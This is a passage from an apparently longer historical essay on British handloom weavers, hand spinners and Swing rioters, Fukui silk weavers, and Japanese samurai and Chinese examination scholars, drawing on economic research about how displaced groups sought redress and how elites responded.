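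Machine-breaking followed a similar course. The Luddite attacks began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire in 1811. In Yorkshire, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth attacked the machines that were replacing them, and in Lancashire, crowds attacked power-loom mills in 1812 and burned one down at Westhoughton. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, and the authorities hanged eight people at Lancaster and seventeen at York. The attacks stopped, though they may have made some manufacturers slower to install power looms. These looms still wove very little of the country's cloth in 1812, so destroying all of them would have removed only a small part of the competition that weavers faced.

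After 1815 many weavers concluded that Parliament would do nothing for them until they could vote. On 16 August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand political reform. Acemoglu and Johnson see a clear link between the weavers' discontent and the meeting. Cavalry charged into the crowd and killed as many as eighteen people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The government responded with new laws restricting large meetings and the radical press, and did not extend the vote.

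Trade collapsed again in the winter of 1825–26. According to the Open University, about 60,000 people in east Lancashire, 40% of the population, were handloom weavers, and at least half of them had little or no work. Between 24 and 27 April 1826, crowds went from mill to mill breaking power looms. They left other property alone and did not intend to harm anyone, which the Open University takes as evidence that they meant to send the government a message about starvation. They may equally have wanted to get rid of the looms, which were a serious threat by then. Soldiers shot several people dead, courts transported others to Australia, and the mill owners replaced the machines.

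### The wage bill of 1835

The weavers got their fullest hearing after the Reform Act of 1832 changed the Commons. Following petitions from more than 112,000 people, a select committee of MPs took evidence in 1834 and 1835. It attributed the weavers' distress to machinery, wartime taxes, currency changes that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign competitors, and price-cutting among manufacturers with low profits. It recommended regulating wages. Maxwell asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill based on a plan by John Fielden, MP for Oldham and one of the largest cotton manufacturers in the country.

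In Hansard's report of the debate, almost nobody denied the weavers' suffering. The MP for Belfast remembered weavers with whitewashed houses and small flower gardens, and said that their families now dressed in rags and were ashamed to appear in public. One opponent, William Clay, did claim that a weaver's family could earn about 25 shillings a week, but Wood's figure for a family near Colne in 1833 is 12 shillings.

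Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, asked how a minimum wage could cure any of the five causes the committee had listed. He also warned that fixing wages in one trade would mean fixing them in all, and then fixing prices. John Bowring, a free-trader who had sat on the committee, gave the most detailed economic objection. If the legal rate was 10 shillings and a starving weaver could find work only at 9, he would take it. Higher rates in one district would drive the work to another, as had happened in Spitalfields in London, where the law had let magistrates set silk weavers' pay for decades. A piece that cost up to 5 shillings and 3 pence to weave in Spitalfields cost 3 shillings to 3 shillings and 6 pence in Manchester. And more expensive handwork would only encourage manufacturers to buy power looms.

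Supporters replied that Parliament already interfered in markets when it suited the powerful. The Corn Laws kept grain prices up for landowners, so one MP who thought a minimum wage absurd in principle said he would vote for it unless the government offered something better. William Gillon, MP for Falkirk, reminded the House that it had just granted £20 million to compensate slave owners for abolition. He offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers, but nobody proposed one. Gillon also said that many respectable manufacturers wanted the bill because rivals who paid starvation wages were undercutting them. Hansard's *Regulation of Wages* records that Norwich employers had already backed such a law in 1827, when over 10,000 weavers there asked for one.

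The House refused even to let Maxwell introduce the bill, by 129 votes to 41.

By 1835, when the weavers had a sympathetic committee, a minimum wage was less likely to work than it would have been in 1808. Bowring's point about the power loom was now sound, because the machine had become cheap and a minimum wage would raise what merchants had to pay without changing what the machine cost. Bowring acknowledged that some members of the committee had seen this and wanted to tax machinery until handwork could compete. He opposed them but called them consistent. In 1808, when there were hardly any power looms, a minimum wage would have carried much less risk of speeding up the weavers' replacement, though it might still have eliminated jobs while export markets were closed.

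### Hearings without a remedy

Parliament heard more from the weavers as their skill lost value. Hardly anyone in Parliament discussed them in the prosperous 1790s, but by the 1830s MPs had printed three large volumes of evidence about them. Hearings required little of the government, though, and MPs often presented the weavers' petitions while rejecting their requests.

The small number of voters before 1832 helps to explain this, but Preston had long allowed nearly every resident man to vote. When its MP John Wood presented a petition from 7,000 local weavers in February 1830, he told the House, according to Hansard, that he disagreed with them about the remedy. That December Preston's voters elected Henry Hunt, who had been the main speaker at Peterloo. In 1835 the MPs for several weaving towns, including Preston, Bolton and Oldham, voted for Maxwell's motion. Bowring's own constituents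 in Kilmarnock had petitioned for wage regulation, and he announced that he would not vote, out of respect for them. Yet Hansard lists him as "paired" with a supporter of the motion, meaning that the two agreed that neither would vote, so he cancelled a vote in its favour.

Weavers' votes could win them a spokesman in Parliament, but not a majority. Most weavers still had no vote after 1832, and even a wider franchise would have left them a minority concentrated in a few counties. The Reform Act gave Manchester its first MPs of the modern era, Poulett Thomson and Mark Philips, and both spoke against the bill. The manufacturers and merchants who gained most from the new franchise had no reason to want more expensive cloth.

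The ban on unions probably hurt weavers most before 1820, when employers still needed them and a strike could cost employers a lot. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, and Clay pointed out in 1835 that weavers were free to combine as much as they liked. By then, a strike by handloom weavers mainly shifted work to power looms.

A royal commission, an inquiry by government appointees, followed between 1837 and 1841. Its reports were detailed enough for Murray (1976), in *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790-1850*, to count 84,560 hand looms at work in Scotland in 1838, just over half of them weaving cotton. The commissioners rejected any regulation of wages and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Keeping children out was sensible, but the advice to leave was of little use to a weaver who was already fifty.

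Many weavers joined Chartism, a mass movement named after the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded the vote for all men, secret ballots and other reforms. Murray describes the Scottish weavers' two main responses to their decline as supporting such movements and trying to form unions. The Chartists' first national petition had about 1.3 million signatures, and the Commons refused to consider it in 1839 by 235 votes to 46. The Commons rejected the second, which had more than 3 million, by a similar margin in 1842. Later parliaments adopted most of the Charter, but when Parliament extended the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867, hardly any cotton handloom weavers remained. Wood puts their number at 3,000 in 1862.

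### What Ricardo conceded

The weavers may have had more effect on economic theory than on the law. In May 1817 Ricardo rejected fellow economist John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. The first edition of Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy*, published that year, did not mention this harm. In the third edition, in 1821, he added a chapter called "On Machinery" and said that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change".

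His new argument concerned how an employer divides capital. Suppose an employer has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay for labour. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The employer consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 to hire workers again. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. The employer still takes £2,000 and is as rich as before, with £7,000 in buildings and tools, a £7,500 machine and £5,500 in goods. But only the £5,500 can pay for labour the following year, so the demand for workers falls by more than half, and those whose wages the other £7,500 would have paid are out of work.

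Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819, when weavers' protests were at their height, and joined its committee on poor relief. They admit that nobody has found when he changed his view, and the example in his chapter does not depend on any facts about weaving. If weavers' pay had fallen before 1820 mainly for other reasons, a misleading case may have helped Ricardo reach a valid conclusion. Other historians read him as less pessimistic, because he expected higher profits to lead to more saving and, eventually, more demand for labour.

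Ricardo did not think that his concession justified helping the weavers by law. In May 1823 the Commons received a petition from hand weavers in Stockport who wanted a minimum wage and complained about improved machinery. One MP insisted that wages were highest where employers used machines. According to Hansard, Ricardo answered that machinery could harm "the working classes generally", even if it did not harm the people in the trade that adopted it. But he opposed any law against its use, because foreign manufacturers would use it anyway. He advised workers to improve their position through prudence, by which he meant limiting their numbers. The House left the petition on the table.

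### The hand spinners

Ricardo's early optimism came partly from the example of spinning, where machines had seemed to do little lasting harm. Crowds attacked spinning machines in the 1770s but stopped after the riots of 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond attributed this to the growth of the cotton trade, which soon gave displaced workers other work, often weaving.

Recent research suggests this was true only in some places. Schneider (2026), in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that in 1770 about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand. That is nearly three times the peak number of cotton handloom weavers. The spinners were nearly all women, with some children. Between 1760 and 1830 machines raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold. In 1851 the textile factory jobs that machine spinning had created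 employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

There are no unemployment statistics for the period, so Schneider compared travellers' reports from around 1770 with parish replies to a government survey of 1834. Of 1,563 parishes, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and another 14% reported no work for them. Of the places that appear in both sources, more than 40% had spinning around 1770 and none reported any in 1834. The replies cannot show how many women lost work, and demand for women's labour on farms was also falling. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

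The spinners left far less political trace than the weavers. In 1780 Parliament held an inquiry into spinning machines in Lancashire but took no action, and a proposal to tax the machines was published the same year. The spinners followed this with nothing like the weavers' half-century of petitions. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, point out that spinners worked at home all over the country, often part-time between harvests and household duties. Weavers were concentrated in particular districts, where tens of thousands could sign the same petition or march to the same mill. Many spinners lived in villages where the men had other trades, and when the spinning work disappeared, the loss appeared as lower family income rather than unemployment.

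Spinning had also given some women enough to live on alone, though rarely enough to support children. When that work disappeared, they depended on men's wages, which in many farming counties were too low to keep a family, and more households turned to poor relief. Parliament's 1834 reform made relief harder to get and offered nothing to replace the lost earnings. Despite their numbers, the spinners had no political voice, because they had no organisation, vote or shared workplace, and few people at the time regarded them as a trade.

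### Power looms in Japan

A later case suggests that power looms did not have to make weavers' skills worthless. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) studies 1,317 silk-weaving factories in Fukui, Japan, between 1904 and 1914. Over that period, the number of power looms there rose from almost none to more than 7,000, while the number of hand looms fell from over 10,000 to about 2,000. The paper compares factories that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village that had not.

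Adopting factories employed about 21 women on average, both before and after the change. One woman now supervised two or more looms, resupplying thread and tying broken ends. Tying fine silk took the same dexterity as hand weaving, and an observer in 1913 noted that women with handloom experience adapted best. Factories also hired more male mechanics. Women's daily pay rose by about 10% relative to pay at factories that did not adopt.

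Across the whole industry, however, women's jobs fell by 20 to 30%. Most of the losses came from factories that closed. These typically had low wages and low output per worker, and could not match the cloth or pay of the power-loom factories. A study of only the firms that bought machines would have missed these losses.

Fukui's weavers had advantages over Lancashire's. Many already worked in factories before power looms arrived, so they did not have to stop working at home. Fukui's hand-loom weavers were already the women whom factory owners wanted for the power looms, whereas British mill owners wanted cheaper workers than the men weaving at home. Few of Fukui's weavers had long careers to lose, since in 1901 more than 90% of female workers in Japanese weaving were under 25 and had been in the job for less than five years.

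Their skill stayed useful but gave them little bargaining power. Each woman's pay rose 10% while she produced two to three times as much cloth, and piece rates on power looms were about half those on hand looms. Employers wrote minimum periods of service into contracts and formed associations to stop one another from poaching workers.

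## The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. Unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials, most of them before April 1831. The labourers had no union or vote, and were even less organised than the handloom weavers, who were still petitioning Parliament. Yet in 1832 Parliament changed the rules for electing the House of Commons for the first time in nearly two centuries. The riots may have been part of the reason, though this doesn't mean that the labourers gained anything from the change.

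### Winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand with a flail, a jointed stick that they swung overhead to beat the crop on a barn floor. The work took stamina more than rare skill, but it came in winter, when farms needed little other labour. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. The paper quotes a landowner near Canterbury who said that in his parish, which had no machines, at least 15 men could find threshing work in the 23 barns until May.

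Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but they improved and spread faster after 1810. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-driven machines about tenfold. Farmers could run them with women and boys, so the machines created no better jobs for the men they replaced.

These men had little to fall back on. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had taken away the pasture where many had kept a cow or a few sheep. Parishes had to support their own poor but not outsiders, which discouraged people from moving in search of work. An earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), reports that rural unemployment was 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and that the gap was about 2 points wider where machines had spread. The published article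 mistakenly gives these gaps as the winter unemployment rates.

Poor harvests, the prospect of a cold winter and news of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the tension. Farmers received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented avenger. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone and also demanded higher pay. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage, something Parliament never granted the weavers. But nothing obliged the farmers to keep paying it once the danger had passed.

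### How much the machines mattered

No census of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that either offered farms with a machine or came from manufacturers who named their customers. They added machines mentioned in farming surveys, then compared the combined data with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of those without one.

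This comparison could understate the machines' effect on rioting if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble. It could also overstate the effect if something else about a parish, such as harsh employers, encouraged both machines and riots. Economists try to get around such problems with an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Caprettini and Voth used soil type as their instrument. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so farmers there had less reason to buy a machine, however likely their workers were to riot.

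After allowing for population, distance from the first riot and other differences, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine led to about 6.5 additional riots (0.214 ÷ 0.033). A simple comparison of parishes with and without machines gives fewer than 0.4 additional riots per machine.

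The larger figure is probably too high, because most threshing machines never appeared in the newspapers. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a machine, only 36 had one advertised. If about one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, the calculation attributes the riots caused by nine machines to each recorded one. The effect per machine would then be about 0.7 riots, still more than twice the average for a parish.

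The machines were very likely a cause of the riots, although nearly three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. Soil might also have affected riots in another way, since wheat farms hired many people for the harvest and had little work for them in winter, so their workers may have been angrier even without machines. But soil type did not predict unrest before 1830, and spending on poor relief was similar on both kinds of land. Voth and Caprettini calculate that their result would remain statistically significant unless this direct effect made up at least about three quarters of soil's total effect on riots.

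Whether labourers had other ways to make a living seems to explain some of the difference. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, where labourers could more easily leave for a job in town, each machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots as in the farther half. The link between machines and riots was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because the soil method does not work well on half the sample, so they relied on simple comparisons.

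The riots may have preserved some winter work, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that the farm labourers were the most successful machine-breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The 2019 revision of the working paper seemed to confirm this. Using advertisements from eight years between 1832 and 1853, Voth and Caprettini estimated that a parish at an average distance from the attacks adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than a parish where an attack took place. The more distant parish also had a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots. Neither finding appears in the published article. Farmers who feared arson may also have kept their machines but stopped advertising them.

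### Why rulers might give up power

Rioters can win concessions while they are dangerous, as the labourers did over wages. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that sharing the vote works better than offering money because rulers cannot easily take the vote back.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. At the start of each year, everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. The elite then either extend the vote or keep power and decide how much money to transfer to the poor. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. If conditions are right, a revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth.

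Suppose that four households in five are poor and earn £50 a year, while the rest earn £300. The highest workable tax is 30%, because above that rate people would shift their wealth into activities the state cannot tax. Sharing the proceeds equally among all households would raise a poor household's income to £65 and lower a rich household's to £240. A revolt that destroyed just over half the country's wealth would leave each poor household with £60 and the rich with nothing.

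The poor would then rather revolt and receive £60 than accept the present order and receive £50. But they would prefer democracy to either, since they could vote for the full tax every year and receive £65. The elite would also prefer democracy to a revolt, since it would leave them with £240 rather than nothing.

The elite could avoid sharing power by promising to pay the full transfer anyway. The trouble is that they have no reason to pay in years when the poor cannot revolt, and the poor know this. If q is the chance that the poor can revolt in any later year, and β is the weight they give to next year's income compared with this year's, the promise is worth on average

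**yearly value of the promise = 65 − β × (1 − q) × 15**

The 15 is the transfer that a poor household loses in each quiet year. If β is 0.9 and the poor can revolt in only one year out of ten, the promise is worth about £53, less than the £60 they would get from a revolt, so only giving them the vote will prevent one. If they can revolt in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth about £62, and the elite can stay in power by paying the transfer.

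Poor people who can threaten the elite nearly all the time are therefore less likely to get the vote than those who can do so only rarely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. In the model, people who can never revolt get neither money nor votes, so it bears on the later question of whether AI weakens the threat of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have since issued a correction, which according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) concerns the proposition about when the elite concede. The exact threshold is therefore less certain than the general point about promises.

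The Reform Act fits this model poorly. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to a minority of the poor would guarantee nothing, because the rich could still outvote them. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were mostly middle-class. The theory has better support across countries. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution facing European governments between 1820 and 1938, and found strong evidence that this threat led to wider voting rights.

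### The election of 1831

The Whigs, whose leaders favoured limited reform, took office in November 1830, at the height of the riots. In March 1831 the Commons approved the principle of their reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a larger majority, and the general election that spring became in effect a referendum on the bill. Only about 344,000 people voted under the old rules. Many lived in small market towns surrounded by farmland, close enough to see the damage from the riots.

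Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats won in 1831 by Whigs and the few Radicals, who wanted more drastic reform. Nationally, this share rose from 42.9% in the 1830 election to 56.6% in 1831. After allowing for earlier support and other local differences, they found that each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points. The share rose by at least 5.2 points more in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots than in the quarter with the fewest. Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the 13.7-point national increase, but 5.2 points is closer to two fifths of it.

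Their other methods give larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the difference was about 14 points. They also used an instrument, the walking time by road to each constituency from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots. Because unrest spread along the main roads, more distant places had fewer riots for reasons that may have had nothing to do with their politics. This method gives an effect of about 2.5 points per riot, enough to explain the whole increase. But English regions at different distances from Kent also differ in many other ways. Once Aidt and Franck allow for latitude and longitude, walking time only weakly predicts riots within 10 kilometres.

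Seeing the riots at close range probably changed votes, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Two simpler checks provide more persuasive evidence: the places that later had riots had not already swung to the Whigs in 1830, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no detectable difference to voting in 1831.

The rioters were not organising for the vote. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters feared radicals and discontented middle-class reformers might exploit a rural uprising. Giving the middle class the vote would deprive a revolution of its most capable leaders. This explains, as the original model does not, how a threat from the poor could produce a reform that left them out.

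Reform could also have failed at several points besides the election. The House of Lords rejected the bill later in 1831, and the king did not promise to appoint enough new lords to pass it until after unrest in the industrial towns in May 1832. Aidt and Franck do not claim to explain why Whig leaders wanted reform, and they expect that it would have come eventually without the riots.

Aidt and Franck found a different pattern in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), which examines the vote of March 1831 that reform won by a majority of one. Violence in the countryside had no detectable effect on how the 466 English MPs present voted. Urban violence seemed to increase support for reform, but not once they accounted for peaceful meetings and petitions in favour of it. Self-interest also mattered, as MPs for the counties, which stood to gain seats, were 27 percentage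 points more likely than other MPs to support the bill. Many MPs spent the winter in London and saw little of the riots, which may be why the unrest affected them less than it affected voters in market towns.

### Reform and the police

In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) see the Reform Act as a step towards stronger repression rather than a concession to the rioters. English landowners had long opposed a professional police force because they feared the Crown would control it. They kept order themselves, as unpaid magistrates and in volunteer cavalry. The monarch also had a lifetime income, the Civil List, which helped buy the loyalty of MPs.

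In 1831 the Whigs put all civil spending under Parliament's control. The Reform Act then abolished many "rotten" boroughs, tiny constituencies where a patron could choose the MP, and gave the vote to people with enough property to resist pressure from above. It also took the vote from poorer men who lived outside the towns where they had been entitled to vote. The electorate shrank in a third of the surviving boroughs.

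The main objection to police forces disappeared once taxpayers' representatives controlled budgets. London had acquired a police force in 1829 under special financial safeguards, and in 1835 Parliament required 178 other towns to set up their own. Using accounts from 81 of these towns, Cox and colleagues estimate that the new police raised municipal spending by about 30% on average.

On this account, the riots mattered because they made the old way of keeping order too expensive. In an earlier draft, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021) found that county MPs were more likely to vote against the Tory government in November 1830 if their counties had seen more riots. Towns with an average number of arrested rioters within 30 kilometres later spent about 77% more per head on police than towns with none. When the Whig government introduced its reform bill, speakers in Parliament were about ten times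 as likely to mention the improper influence of the Crown and aristocracy as the danger of revolution.

Cox and colleagues also question why people near the riots would have been more afraid of a national revolution than people elsewhere who read the same newspapers. But watching a neighbour's barn burn may frighten people more than reading about it does. Fear and the cost of keeping order would also have risen in the same places, so it is hard to separate their effects by looking at where the riots happened.

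The timing is a problem for the police explanation, because the government did not announce its plans for urban police until December 1831, about six months after the election. Cox and colleagues reply that some voters may have expected such plans, while others may have rewarded the Whigs for suppressing the riots. Aidt and Franck had tested the second possibility. The Whigs did gain more where courts had sentenced rioters harshly, but they gained less where the government had set up special courts to try them, and controlling for both did not change the effect of nearby riots.

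Whig leaders probably wanted reform more to limit the Crown than because of the riots, but the riots probably do more to explain why they won enough seats to pass it. Under either explanation, the labourers influenced events by putting pressure on people with formal power, but could not decide how those people would respond.

### What the labourers got

The Reform Act gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and to county tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent. No farm labourer could meet either test on his wages. By the time the Act passed, the courts had sentenced 252 rioters to death, and the authorities had hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

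The reformed Parliament soon weakened the labourers' bargaining position. A royal commission on poor relief had investigated the riots and attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment. The Poor Law of 1834 nevertheless aimed to stop relief for able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse. A man who could no longer find threshing work in winter therefore faced a harsher alternative if he refused the wage a farmer offered. Aidt and Franck list the law among the policies that favoured the existing elite.

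Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that places that gained seats sent more petitions to Parliament after 1832, while places that lost seats sent fewer. Representation seems to have encouraged people to petition, which would have widened the gap between those who had gained representation and those who had not.

In 1884 Parliament gave householders in the counties the vote on the same terms that urban workers had had since 1867. Most farm labourers with a home of their own could vote for the first time at the general election of 1885, about 55 years after the riots. Many of the others had to wait until 1918.

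## Samurai and Chinese examination scholars, 1870–1911

The samurai of Japan and the examination scholars of China belonged to their countries' elites, unlike England's farm labourers, who had no say in government. The labourers lost their winter work to a machine, whereas the samurai and scholars had their qualifications cancelled by their own governments. Between 1869 and 1876 Japan's government ended the samurai's hereditary claim to public office, military service and a state income. In September 1905 China's government abolished the examinations that had given men access to office and privilege for more than 1,300 years.

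Samurai and Chinese examination scholars lost their positions by government decree, whereas handloom weavers lost theirs to machines. Power looms reduced merchants' need for weavers, but the Japanese and Chinese governments still needed people to rule, teach and fight. They changed whom they would accept, so a displaced samurai or scholar could hope to qualify again under the new rules. He also knew that the government was responsible, and that it could withdraw the decree, pay compensation for it or fall because of it. Weavers had no one comparable to hold responsible, because nobody had decided that handloom weaving should become cheap. Conscription in Japan came closest to what a machine does, because it opened the samurai's military work to anyone the state chose to train.

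### How Japan bought out the samurai

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, birth decided a man's occupation. Samurai families filled most posts in government, the army and the police and could not legally go into trade, while commoners could not hold public office. Samurai households received a yearly stipend, measured in rice, which passed from father to son. Sakeda and Akita estimate in *The Samurai Disestablished* that the class made up 5 or 6% of some thirty million people. After two centuries of peace, many samurai were administrators more than warriors.

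Other samurai ended these privileges. The rebels who overthrew the shogun in 1868 were mostly middle- and lower-ranking samurai, many from four domains that the Tokugawa had kept out of power (Matsumoto and Okazaki 2017, *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change*). Their new government, named after the Meiji emperor, took over the feudal lords' domains and, with them, the duty to pay every samurai in the country. According to Samurai Archives, a reference site, stipends took up as much as half of state revenue around 1873.

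In 1871 the Japanese government allowed samurai to stop wearing their swords, and in 1872 it let them farm and trade. The conscription law of 1873 made commoners liable for military service too. In 1876 the government banned samurai from wearing swords in public and made the conversion of their stipends compulsory. SamuraiWiki (2016) describes these two measures together as the final step in abolishing the class.

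The conversion had at first been voluntary. From December 1873, samurai with stipends below 100 koku (about 18,000 litres of rice) could exchange them for a sum worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8% interest. The National Archives of Japan, in *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*, describes this as a way to cut the treasury's costs. It was also meant to give samurai capital to buy government land cheaply. Sakeda and Akita report that 94,656 accepted within three years. In 1876 the government made conversion compulsory. Samurai with stipends of ¥1,000 a year or more received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income, paying 5%, and those with less received bonds worth up to 14 years' income, paying at most 7%.

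These terms cost the richest samurai the largest share of their income. Bonds worth five years' income at 5% paid a quarter of the old income each year, while bonds worth fourteen years' income at 7% paid 98% of it. According to Samurai Archives, actual losses ranged from 10 to 75%. But the poorer samurai had little to lose, since the government had already cut stipends in the defeated domains almost to subsistence level. Fixed interest also bought less whenever prices rose, unlike a stipend paid in rice. The volunteers of 1873 may have fared worst. Their bonds paid only 24% of the old stipend each year, so they had to invest the cash well to do as well as a poor samurai who had waited.

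Some samurai wanted to give up their stipends. In 1874 Abei Iwane, from a domain that had fought on the losing side in 1868, wrote an angry letter to his prefectural governor for preventing him from doing so. Abei argued that unearned income was unfair to other classes and discouraged samurai from finding new work. Sakeda and Akita think the governor was probably trying to protect people who would struggle without the money. Only 10 to 20% of the local samurai were willing to give it up. Abei was unusual, and he had already worked in the new prefectural administration. He went on to sit in Japan's first parliament and became vice-president of its lower house in 1893. In 1882 an inspector found that few former samurai in Ishikawa prefecture had succeeded with the businesses that government loans had helped them start. Most had no work, and they increasingly faced hunger and cold. The inspector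 blamed laziness, but the law had kept samurai out of business until 1872, so they had had little chance to learn it.

### The Satsuma rebellion and after

Several groups of former samurai rebelled in the mid-1870s despite receiving compensation. The largest rising came in 1877, the year after the compulsory conversion and the sword ban. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped to found the Meiji government but left it after losing a dispute over whether to invade Korea. Samurai Archives' *Meiji period* describes the rebels as deeply aggrieved at losing their income, official careers and status. They came from Satsuma, even though it was one of the domains that had won in 1868.

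The government's conscript army defeated the rebel samurai. Samurai had been able to threaten rulers because they were the ones with weapons and training, but the war showed that the state could fight without their consent. No later rising came close to threatening the government.

Discontented former samurai turned to politics instead. They were prominent in the early "freedom and people's rights" movement, which demanded an elected parliament, and many Japanese historians have regarded its first phase as a campaign for samurai rights. The government promised a parliament in 1881 and opened it in 1890. This does not fit well with Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, in which people who cannot revolt get neither money nor votes, because the samurai were no longer a military threat when the government made the concession. But only large taxpayers could vote, so most former samurai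 with small incomes probably could not. Some of the highest-ranking families regained formal power through a new peerage in 1884 and a House of Peers in 1890.

### Who held office afterwards

Former samurai kept a disproportionate share of the best positions. Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues (2024), in *A Rise of New Elites?*, digitised five editions of a Japanese Who's Who published between 1903 and 1939. People registered as former samurai made up about 5% of the population. Among men who reached secondary-school age shortly before a wave of school building in the 1890s, they supplied 31.9% of elite public servants, 26.9% of leading scholars, lawyers, judges and physicians, and 11.7% of top business managers, although the law had once excluded samurai from business.

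These ratios may overstate how well the samurai did. Ichimura and colleagues note that former samurai were about 10% of the population early in the Meiji period and that some later moved into the commoner category. If the unsuccessful were more likely to move, the remaining 5% would look more successful than the original class had been. The Who's Who also covers only the top of each occupation, so it leaves out ordinary teachers, policemen and clerks, as well as the men the inspector met in Ishikawa.

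The advantage of samurai families in the officer corps declined slowly. Their men made up 61 of 68 naval cadets in 1874, 89 of 199 in 1901 and 46 of 240 in 1935.

Schooling was one way the advantage passed to people who had never received a stipend. Before 1868, nearly all schools above elementary level were for samurai. In 1886 the government limited each prefecture to one publicly funded secondary school, but it lifted the limit in 1891, and most prefectures built a second within ten years. In *The Last or Lasting Samurai?*, Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues (2025) compared men who were just young enough to attend the second school in their prefecture with men who were slightly too old. The new schools raised the number of elite public servants from samurai families by 79% and the number of elite business managers from commoner families by 24%. Samurai families were more likely to send their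 sons on to higher education, which helps explain why the sons went into government.

Nearly all of this increase came from men whose fathers had not been in the elite. The samurai thus kept their hold on public office partly because new samurai families replaced those at the top. Any one samurai family's position was much less secure than the group's share suggests. Still, having an elite father helped greatly in any class. *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025) estimates that sons of elite fathers were about 30 times as likely as other men to join the elite.

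Old rank became more valuable again once the new regime was secure. Matsumoto and Okazaki studied 2,980 members of the government elite listed in 1915 and compared those born before 1868 with those born later. Few of the older men had fathers from the old regime's elite. That share was higher among the younger men, and so was the share from commoner families, so the share of ordinary samurai, who had led the revolution, must have fallen. In the younger group, a man's rank at court also depended more on his father's standing and less on his own talent. Tokyo University of Science (2023), summarising the published version of the research, calls this a decline in educational meritocracy. Age may explain part of the pattern, because the younger men were under 48 in 1915, and an heir can inherit a title while an official of the same age is still working his way up.

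Much less is known about descendants outside the elite. *Samurai Descendants and Social Mobility* (Yasuda 1969) used a 1965 national survey that gave the first figures since 1904 on how many people came from samurai families.

### China's examinations

Almost any man in China could try to join the elite by examination. Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, describe three levels of exam. A man who passed the first, held in his prefecture, joined the lower gentry. He paid no taxes, could not be flogged, and could earn money by teaching, assisting officials or managing local affairs. The second exam, held in the provincial capital, made him eligible for junior office, and the third, in Beijing, for senior office. Men holding the three degrees were on average about 24, 30 and 35 years old.

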